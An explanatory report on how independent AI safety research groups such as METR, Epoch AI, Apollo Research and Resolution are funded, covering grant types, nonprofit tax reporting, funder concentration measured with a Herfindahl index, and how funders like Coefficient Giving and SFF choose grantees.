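# How grant funding sustains independent AI safety research groups

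## Independent research groups and the kinds of money they live on

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that build these systems, and some in universities and government institutes. The rest happens in independent organisations, often nonprofits only a few years old. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Epoch AI gathers data on where the technology is heading. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, looks for mathematical and experimental reasons to trust an AI system's behaviour in untested situations.

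Independent AI safety research groups mostly give their results away, so they need someone else, usually a foundation or a wealthy individual, to cover salaries, rent and computing bills. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The money comes in several legal and practical forms, and people in the field use the terms for them loosely.

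### What counts as independent

An independent research group is an organisation that does research and is not part of a university, an AI company or a government. This definition depends on who runs the organisation and employs its researchers, not on who funds it. That makes it easy to apply, but a group can meet it and still be much less independent than the word suggests.

A university laboratory funded partly by philanthropy does not count as independent, because it is still part of the university. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $170,000 in general support to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab. The recipient on record is Cornell University, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, which reproduces the fund's grant records. Wang's lab may choose its topics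 as freely as any nonprofit does, but it belongs to Cornell. Companies also fund research inside universities. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) describes a firm called Mace AI funding a doctoral student who works on interpretability and safety at the University of Virginia, and that student likewise remains part of the university.

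Apollo Research is harder to classify. It tests leading models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Until 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in money and handles legal duties on a project's behalf. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter, citing fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations. By May it was running evaluation campaigns with AI developers and building Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

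Apollo counts as independent if "AI company" means a company that develops frontier models, but not if it means anyone who sells AI software. The first definition seems better, because the reason for excluding AI companies is that a developer has its own models to defend, and Apollo has none. It has customers that develop such models, but that raises a separate concern about its income. On the first definition, Apollo is an independent group that is moving away from relying on grants.

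Philanthropists can still put money into such a company, but as investors. According to Manifund's digest, the equity from Coefficient Giving's investments in AI companies goes by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in firms that its AI policy funding might affect. Luthien, a smaller nonprofit, is also converting to a public benefit corporation, because it had joined a start-up programme that only takes for-profit companies and found that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence.

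Some nonprofits start with a single funder. Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million and is its only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources later. Resolution meets the test for independence because it is a separate organisation with its own staff and research plan, but it would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support. The independence that Resolution's founders call important is independence from AI companies. They considered joining one and decided against it, partly because their research might find only obstacles to making AI safe, and in that case "it is easier to be loud from the outside."

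OpenAI uses "independent" more broadly still. It funded alignment research through a UK government research organisation and described the grant's purpose as supporting an independent ecosystem of researchers. Here "independent" means outside OpenAI, even when OpenAI funds the work. A nonprofit that took such money would also pass the organisational test, so passing it doesn't show whether a funder has influence.

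### What a university supplies, and what researchers gain by leaving

A university has income that doesn't depend on any particular research project, such as tuition. Many universities also have an endowment, which is invested money whose returns help cover running costs. When a professor wins a research grant, the university normally takes part of it for overhead, which means shared costs such as rent, accounting and management. An independent group has to pay for all of this from its grants and donations, or go without.

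The rules of AI Forge illustrate how researchers combine different sources of funding. The NSF (National Science Foundation) announced this US research programme in June 2026 with DARPA, the defence department's research agency. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, a project's lead researcher need only commit 20% of their working time. The budget, capped at $1.5 million in the first cycle, may include part of a professor's salary, the cost of releasing them from teaching, students' tuition and indirect costs. This suits someone whose university pays for the rest of their time, but a nonprofit researcher with no teaching post would need another grant to cover it.

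Only US universities and military academies may apply to lead an AI Forge project. Nonprofit researchers, like everyone else, must join under a university as a subcontractor or partner, with the approval of the programme's administrator. This exclusion is awkward because many independent groups work on the programme's topics: interpretability (making a model's decisions understandable to people), control (producing evidence that a model stays within bounds) and robustness against deliberate attack.

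Independent groups probably don't lose much money by being ineligible for AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities, outlined projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with several awards expected annually. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses, so most eligible universities will also get nothing. Access to computing may matter more. NSF wants the programme to connect academics with frontier-scale compute and models, and applicants leave cloud costs out of their main budget estimate. A small nonprofit would have to raise money for the same machines.

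The university route also restricts what researchers can work on. The research challenges in AI Forge came out of a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other parts of government. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one of those challenges, so researchers with other priorities have to seek funding elsewhere.

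Resolution is the best-documented case of researchers leaving other jobs to join a grant-funded group. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit whose staff are now joining Resolution. Others come from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution reports that it took six weeks to go from a first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant. It pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, but doesn't offer equity as AI companies do. It plans to spend heavily on compute, both for AI models that help with the reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments. It also plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy over what their teams study, including theoretical work that the founders think AI companies neglect.

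All of this comes from announcements that are also job adverts, and Resolution's founders are not typical applicants. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, was previously chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. Six weeks is likely near the fast end. Coefficient Giving promises a decision within three months in its open calls, and Luthien's complaint about slow grants dates from the same year. The pay and compute also depend on the size of the award, and very few groups have one like Resolution's.

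### Donations, grants, contracts and support in kind

A donation is money that someone gives to a group without requiring a competitive application or a particular piece of work. A grant is money that an institution awards after assessing the group or its proposal, often for a fixed period. Contract income is payment for a service or product that the payer receives. In-kind support is anything useful that isn't money, such as desk space, staff time or free use of a computer.

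In-kind support matters more in AI research than in most fields because the equipment is expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers researchers free use of 80 A100 GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models, on the grounds that many people outside industry could not otherwise do advanced safety research. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants request any combination of a grant, office space and compute. Together these cover a fair amount of what a university department provides.

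A donation can be hard to distinguish from a grant. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a public list of the group's larger supporters, lists $600,000 of general support from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025, labelled as a donation from a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money goes). It also lists $451,000 of general support from SFF in October 2026. Both payments may have come from Tallinn's money, because he funds SFF, joined since 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer. SFF's payment is a grant because SFF's evaluators compare applicants before any money is paid. Tallinn's looks like a donation, but the classification depends on whether an evaluator assessed Epoch beforehand, which the entry doesn't show.

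Contract income is easier to recognise. Epoch's list has a separate section for collaborations and consultations, whose partners include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the investment firm Bridgewater and the EU's AI Office. Epoch aims to charge at least industry consulting rates so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit mainly into its public research. The list also includes METR, for a software engineering benchmark, so one independent group can apparently be another's client.

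Some research payments are hard to classify as grants or contracts. A foundation may pay for a study that it wants to read, or a ministry may pay for research that it also intends to use. US accountants ask whether the payer gets something of comparable value in return. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for American companies and nonprofits, put that test into a 2018 standard after nonprofits had trouble deciding how to book their grants, the Journal of Accountancy reported. According to *FASB Clarifies Scope and Accounting Guidance for Contributions Received and Contributions Made*, a guide to the standard by the accounting firm KSM, neither public benefit nor the payer's satisfaction at advancing its own mission counts as value to the payer. So when a foundation whose purpose is to reduce the risks of AI pays for research that reduces them, it receives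 no comparable value in return for accounting purposes, and its payment is a contribution.

### Restrictions and conditions

General support is a grant or donation that a group may spend on any of its work. The group may spend a restricted grant only on a named project or purpose. Epoch lists both kinds from Coefficient Giving in 2026. It received $22.7 million in general support in October, and earlier in the year it received $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for a compute budget. About an eighth of Coefficient's money to Epoch that year was tied to a purpose. If the tracker turned out cheaper than planned, Epoch could not simply move the difference to a new idea. It could use the general support for that, or for running costs such as an accountant.

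A restriction limits what a group may do with grant money, while a condition determines whether the group gets or keeps it. Under the 2018 standard, a contribution is conditional if the agreement both sets a barrier the recipient must overcome and lets the payer take the money back or stop paying if the recipient fails. A grant can have a restriction, a condition, both or neither.

Matching pledges are a common condition on grants. Longterm Wiki's copy of the records lists SFF's 2025 award to METR as $548,000, with $120,000 given outright and $428,000 in matching pledges that become payable as other donors give. Without other donations, METR would presumably have received only the $120,000.

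Accountants treat a grant as conditional even when the condition is easy to meet. VSCPA's *How to Handle Nonprofit Contributions*, guidance from Virginia's society of certified public accountants, gives the example of a charity that has always helped 1,000 people a week and receives a grant on condition that it helps 100. The charity will almost certainly meet the target, but it can't count the money as revenue until it does, because the accounting standard no longer lets charities ignore a condition just because they are likely to meet it. So a group may be practically certain of receiving money that isn't in its accounts. It may also announce a large award and never receive a good part of it.

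### How the money looks on Form 990

The main public record of an American nonprofit's income is Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Outsiders usually start there to find out how a group is funded. The form distinguishes clearly between some kinds of income but not at all between others.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a group reports gifts and grants together on line 1, as contributions, because the payer did not get fair market value in return. Line 1 has subdivisions, including one for government grants, but money from foundations, individuals and donor-advised funds normally all goes into the same residual box. Income from services goes on line 2, as program service revenue. The form therefore separates contract income from donations and grants, but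 the contributions total does not distinguish a supporter's donation from a grant awarded after months of review.

Whether a payment counts as a contribution or as program service revenue depends on who primarily benefits, not on what the payer calls it. The IRS says this explicitly about government payments, whether the agreement is labeled a "grant" or a "contract." In its example, an agency pays a clinic to give vaccinations. The payment is a contribution if the clinic vaccinates the general public, but program service revenue if it vaccinates the agency's own employees.

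METR reported $13.6 million in contributions on its 2024 return, 99.7% of its revenue, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings. The remaining 0.3% was investment income, and METR reported no income from selling its services (listed as "program services"). The figures don't show how much came from funders who had examined METR's work closely and how much from people who simply liked it.

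Two other reporting rules affect AI research groups in particular. Under standard accounting, a group that is promised a grant over several years records the present value of the whole commitment at the start, so it can show one enormous year followed by lean ones even though the payments arrive evenly. A conditional award isn't recorded until the group meets the condition. Under the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, groups report gifts of property but not gifts of services, so a group would report a donated server but not free hours on somebody else's.

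The US Treasury announced in April 2026 that it would revise the tax-exempt form to show government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship more clearly, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS to Revise Tax-Exempt Form Amid Nonprofit Crackdown* (2026). The purpose was to catch fraud and abuse. The change would make it easier to trace the funding of groups that receive money through a sponsor, as Apollo once did. The announced aims do not include separating private donations from foundation grants.

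### Four payments

METR describes itself as "funded by donations", and its list of donors includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, SFF and the UK's AI Security Institute. The description is correct in tax terms, but by the definitions above the list includes both grants and donations. The SFF money is a grant, since SFF's evaluators assess applicants against one another. The money from the large foundations is very probably grant money too, as such institutions rarely pay without some review. The AI Security Institute is part of a government, so its payment is most likely a public grant unless it was buying a service. Gifts from individuals are donations in the strict sense, but a good part of the funders listed probably vetted METR before giving it money.

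METR also earns contract income from the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models. Under a technical assistance contract, the office pays METR for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The office receives this help directly, as the agency does when a clinic vaccinates its employees, though the public may also benefit from a better-informed regulator. The income therefore seems to belong on line 2 of Form 990. METR's 2024 return has nothing on that line, which suggests that the money came later. METR describes the contract income as a small part of its total income.

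METR receives what it calls a "significant" quantity of free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies meter the use of their models, from companies whose models it evaluates. METR has taken no cash from AI companies, but the tokens are in-kind support, and without them it would have to buy access or do fewer experiments. They seem to count as donated services, in which case they would be missing from its tax return. If a foundation bought the same tokens and gave them to METR, METR would probably have to report their market value, since the IRS has a charity leave out hotel rooms donated by the hotel itself but report rooms that a third party bought and gave. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 for Epoch's compute budget is reported as income because it came as money.

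Some of the free tokens METR receives are arguably not a gift. A company that wants an outside assessment of its model has to let the assessor run it, much as a client has to give an auditor access to its records. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and this argument doesn't apply to those.

Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million is conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs, so Resolution can't yet count on having the full amount to spend. Coefficient Giving assessed Resolution and made an award, so the $52 million is part of a grant. It is also conditional in the accounting sense if Coefficient may keep the money should Resolution fall short. Hiring is a clear barrier. Compute needs are a less clear one, because a research group can always use more computing, and the announcement doesn't say how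 much need is enough or who decides. That half of the condition may work more like a reserve fund than a test.

The labels describe the funding rather poorly in these four cases. METR's "donations" include money that came after close scrutiny, its "no funding from AI companies" allows for a valuable gift from them, and Resolution's "$160M grant" includes $52 million that might not come. On Form 990, that grant would go on the same line as METR's gifts from individuals. It is more useful to ask who assessed the group before funding it, because only an assessment can provide information about the quality of the work. The conditions also matter because they determine how much of the money a group can plan around. The number of funders matters too. METR names more than a dozen and could probably lose one of the smaller ones without closing a project, while Resolution for now has only Coefficient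 Giving.

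## Who funds AI safety research and how concentrated the money is

Resolution depends entirely on one funder, and the field as a whole is not far from that. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists and about 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. AI safety has relied on a handful of rich people for most of its history, though not always the same ones.

### Small donors, then Open Philanthropy

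The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its early budgets were small by today's standards. In the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of lifetime giving, counts 4,872 contributors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most, $15.9 million, although its first grant in the timeline was only in 2016. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. The Thiel Foundation gave $1.6 million, and Jaan Tallinn gave about the same in his own name. Well over a hundred people gave between $5,000 and $100,000.

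Open Philanthropy had entered the field a year earlier. In January 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute planned to award about $6 million in a first round and drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy followed the review closely, decided there were more good proposals than money to fund them, and added $1,186,000. The shortage arose partly because the institute had to distribute Musk's money in equal yearly amounts over three years, which made it hard to spend in full on projects lasting one or two. The round funded 37 projects with about $7 million. Coefficient's 2026 award to Resolution alone is more than twenty times that amount.

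*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that in 2016 Open Philanthropy raised AI risk to near the top of its priorities and gave $5.5 million, its biggest grant in the field at the time, to help launch a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. So much of this early institutional money went to academics. MIRI was the main exception among the groups mentioned here. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

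### The FTX Future Fund

For some months in 2022, the field seemed likely to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund launched in late February, funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

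*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in the four months to the end of June. AI received the most awards, 76, but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good, received $34 million, and work on biological risks received $30 million. The Future Fund was therefore a smaller AI safety funder than its total suggests, although $20 million in that time was a lot for the field.

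FTX failed that November. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, Fortune (2022) reported. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The fund had tried several ways of choosing grants at once, but the money for all of them came from one man's fortune, which depended mostly on a single company.

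Annual funding from SFF, Tallinn's grantmaking vehicle, stayed between $33 million and $41 million from 2023 to 2025. The large increase came from Open Philanthropy.

### Coefficient Giving's totals

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

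Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, possibly within a few years. Coefficient also expects many new donors, though it acknowledges that their money might not arrive, and it wants research groups to be big enough to use that money well. Groups need time to hire and plan, so on this view a dollar is worth more to them today than in two years.

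Some of the $1 billion committed for 2026 will pay for research in 2027 and later, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years, and Redwood Research, a lab known for its work on controlling untrusted AI systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch lists $22.7 million in general support for October 2026, a third of its renewal, so it seems to record the grant one year at a time. If Coefficient counts the full $68 million in its 2026 total, its figure for the grant is three times Epoch's.

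Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $409 million instead of $351 million because Manifund added up two public lists of grants on Coefficient's website: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. The broader fund probably includes some grants that Coefficient doesn't count as AI safety. The lists are also incomplete, since Coefficient's own $351 million is larger than everything published under the AI fund, even though it doesn't appear to include AI policy. Nobody outside Coefficient can say how much the extra grants inflate Manifund's total or how much the missing ones reduce it.

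The published lists are even less useful for 2026. When Manifund counted the grants on them in autumn, they totaled $286.9 million, less than Coefficient committed in August. The grants to Resolution and Redwood were missing from the lists.

### Other foundations and pooled funds

Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, is the largest of the other established funders. It directed more than $60 million in 2025. It set a target of $200 million for 2026 on a recruitment page it has since taken down, and more recently it has promised only that the year will be "substantially bigger". Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, plans to give up to $100 million across these and other areas, such as animal welfare.

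The Astralis Foundation, based in the UK and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and works mainly on Europe and Asia. It had raised over $60 million for 2026 by August and hoped to reach about $100 million. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, which will rule out a growing share of the available funding.

Several smaller funds aim to move quickly or to reach people the big foundations miss. Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 with a streamlined version of SFF's selection process and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has roughly one full-time employee and gave an estimated $15 million in 2025. BlueDot Impact, originally a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants, nearly all in 2026, averaging about $7,000 each.

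Not every source has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund could find no sign that the money materialised.

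### Governments and AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government running a fund for independent researchers. It has more than £27 million and typically awards a project between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing and expert help. A good part of the money is private. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant from OpenAI (about £5.6 million), which is roughly a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF have also contributed. The institute therefore contributes partly through its staff and review process, and OpenAI says its grant pays for more projects that had already passed that review.

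The whole fund is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, close to what SFF gave in 2025 and a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. The American AI Forge programme is for university-led projects, so governments remain a fairly minor source of money for independent groups.

AI companies have given relatively little cash through joint funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn, and it raised a little over $10 million. Its second group of 11 grantees, which included Apollo Research, the nonprofit FAR.AI, universities and commercial firms, shared more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now seems to be winding down. Nvidia has promised computing rather than cash to British research on the safety and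 security of AI agents, and values this commitment at $250 million over five years.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a much bigger funder than any of these. One of its three priority programmes is "AI resilience", which it describes as practical technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The programme also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this programme, but by November it hadn't published a list of them, so the amount that went to independent research groups is unknown.

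### How concentrated the giving is

Manifund's figures for each funder, in millions of dollars, give the following shares.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
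| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund and predecessor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

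H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, written as a fraction, and n is the number of funders. H is 1 if one funder gives everything and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so H barely changes when another small fund opens.

For 2025, Coefficient contributes 0.722², or 0.522, to the index, and the other seven funders with figures add 0.019, for a total of 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.292 and the other twelve add 0.038, for a total of 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

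The fall in concentration between the two years is less certain than its high level in both. The 2025 column is mostly past giving, while the 2026 column mixes money already given with targets, upper limits and guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. Without it, Coefficient's expected share is 62% and the index is 0.42. Coefficient says it is on track to give $1 billion, but Longview and Macroscopic may well fall short of $200 million and $100 million, which would raise the index further. Part of the apparent fall also comes from gaps in the 2025 data, since Astralis and GTR, a Berlin fund backed by a technology investor, were probably already giving that year.

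Coefficient's uncertain 2025 total matters much less. With $351 million in place of $409 million, its share is 69% and the index is 0.50.

### What the grant data leave out

Some money appears twice in the table. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund spent most of its last money through Lightcone Commons. Manifund points out that these overlaps are small next to the total of $1.85 billion. They still make the field look a little more diverse than it is.

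The table also includes grants to university laboratories, policy organisations and training programmes, as well as to independent research groups. Schmidt Sciences, for example, concentrates on academic work. The table omits contract income, the Alignment Project and direct gifts from individuals, such as Tallinn's $600,000 to Epoch. Coefficient's share of independent research groups' income could therefore be higher or lower than 54%.

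Manifund has tried to fill some of the gaps with Trace, a database of individual grants. When it launched in August 2026, Trace listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace* (2026). By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion. Most of its records are copied automatically from funders' public lists, and Manifund fills in some unreported amounts with rough estimates, which it marks as such.

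Gr ​ants are easier to track when funders publish them. Trace records $47 million for AISTOF over its lifetime but can itemise only 9% of it. Trace also estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the bulletin forecasts $40 million based on private communications. Even open funders' records can be incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, that appear in its own payout chart. These records cover small public grants more reliably than very large recent ones, which can distort studies of which groups get funded because a single award can be worth $160 million.

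### Counting donors instead of institutions

SFF used to be separate from Coefficient in both its funding and its decisions. Its funding became less separate in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main round. Of the $63.13 million recommended in that round, Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46%.

Coefficient's main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If all of its money counts as theirs, moving the $29.03 million from SFF's row to their row raises their share of expected 2026 giving from 54.0% to 55.6%, and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. Moskovitz also tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which would add a little more.

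Longview and Astralis, however, pass on money from many donors. If each of those donors were tiny, splitting their two rows by donor would lower the index by about 0.015, nearly cancelling the increase, but it wouldn't reduce the couple's share. Coefficient is also looking for other donors, and any money it already receives from them should be subtracted from that share.

Whether to measure concentration by donors or by institutions depends on the risk in question. SFF's evaluators can support a group that Coefficient's staff have turned down, even when Moskovitz pays for the grant, so the field has more independent evaluators than independent major donors. But both funders would have less to give if Moskovitz and his wife lost their money or their interest in AI.

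Donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

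*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth if both companies go public. This is a modelled figure for all causes, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026. Coefficient's share would drop to about a quarter if its giving stayed at $1 billion.

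The Herfindahl index would probably also fall a long way, since the new money would come from thousands of people. But the index doesn't account for many of them holding the same shares, so a crash in AI stocks could cut the giving of hundreds of donors in the same month. These shareholdings also create conflicts of interest for groups that evaluate AI companies.

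## How funders decide which groups to support

New donors with AI fortunes will have to choose which research groups to support, or find someone to choose for them. Existing funders mostly do this in one of four ways: their staff investigate groups, a panel of evaluators uses the S-process, regrantors spend individual budgets, or reviewers choose among applications to an open call.

### Investigation by a foundation's staff

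Coefficient Giving's grants usually start with its own research rather than an application. A staff member, the investigator, talks to a group about its plans and recommends an amount. In 2026 Coefficient reduced the number of people who have to agree, and it says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Donors can presumably also stop a grant, since the money is theirs.

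Coefficient also shortened its investigations and dropped some steps for grants that are clearly above its bar. Its main example is an initial grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation, while Resolution waited six weeks for a grant sixteen times as large. Neither Tsimerman nor Resolution's founders are typical applicants.

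An investigator can see private plans and budgets, and can also change them. Coefficient's grantmakers encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI to propose bigger plans, then recommended funding them. This may well be good grantmaking, but someone who helped enlarge a plan is no longer a detached judge of it. A mistake also costs more now. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, the same year it cut the number of approvals.

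Several other large funders look for their own grantees. Manifund reports that Macroscopic doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives and that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. But Coefficient now invites people to propose new AI safety organisations through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brings in outside evaluators for each round. The funders agree on four to twelve evaluators and make the final decisions on grants, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation" because software shows everyone how the money would be divided if they changed their minds.

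An application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the round. About 40 people, called speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out in these quick grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received a speculation grant. An evaluator can add an application directly but rarely does, so the speculators have a lot of power over who gets considered.

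Each evaluator reads applications, sees the other evaluators' notes, and draws a curve for each group. The curve, called a marginal value function, shows how valuable the evaluator thinks each additional dollar to that group would be. It usually slopes downward, because a group spends its first dollars on what it needs most. Software turns the curves into a provisional set of grants. The evaluators then vote on which topics to discuss, debate them, and revise their curves until the last meeting.

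Meanwhile, the funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, and these curves determine how much money each evaluator directs. The funders can adjust the final amounts or ignore the process altogether. In 2023 the evaluators recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but Jaan Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

### A worked example

Suppose evaluators A and B have $4 million to divide among groups X, Y and Z in steps of $1 million. They value each successive million as follows.

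| Evaluator and group | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A on X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A on Y | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A on Z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B on X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B on Y | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| B on Z | 9 | 5 | 1 |

If they take turns and A goes first, the money goes out like this:

1. A gives $1 million to X, which A values at 10.
2. B gives $1 million to Z, which B values at 9.
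3. A gives $1 million to Y, because Y's first million is worth 8 to A and X's second is worth only 6.
4. B gives another $1 million to Z. Y already has its first million from A, so a second would be worth 4 to B, while Z's second is worth 5.

X and Y end up with $1 million each and Z with $2 million.

Now suppose the software averages their values first. The first million is worth 6 at X, 7.5 at Y and 5 at Z, so each group gets one. A second million is worth 3.5 at X, 4.5 at Y and 2.5 at Z, so the last million goes to Y. X gets $1 million, Y $2 million and Z $1 million.

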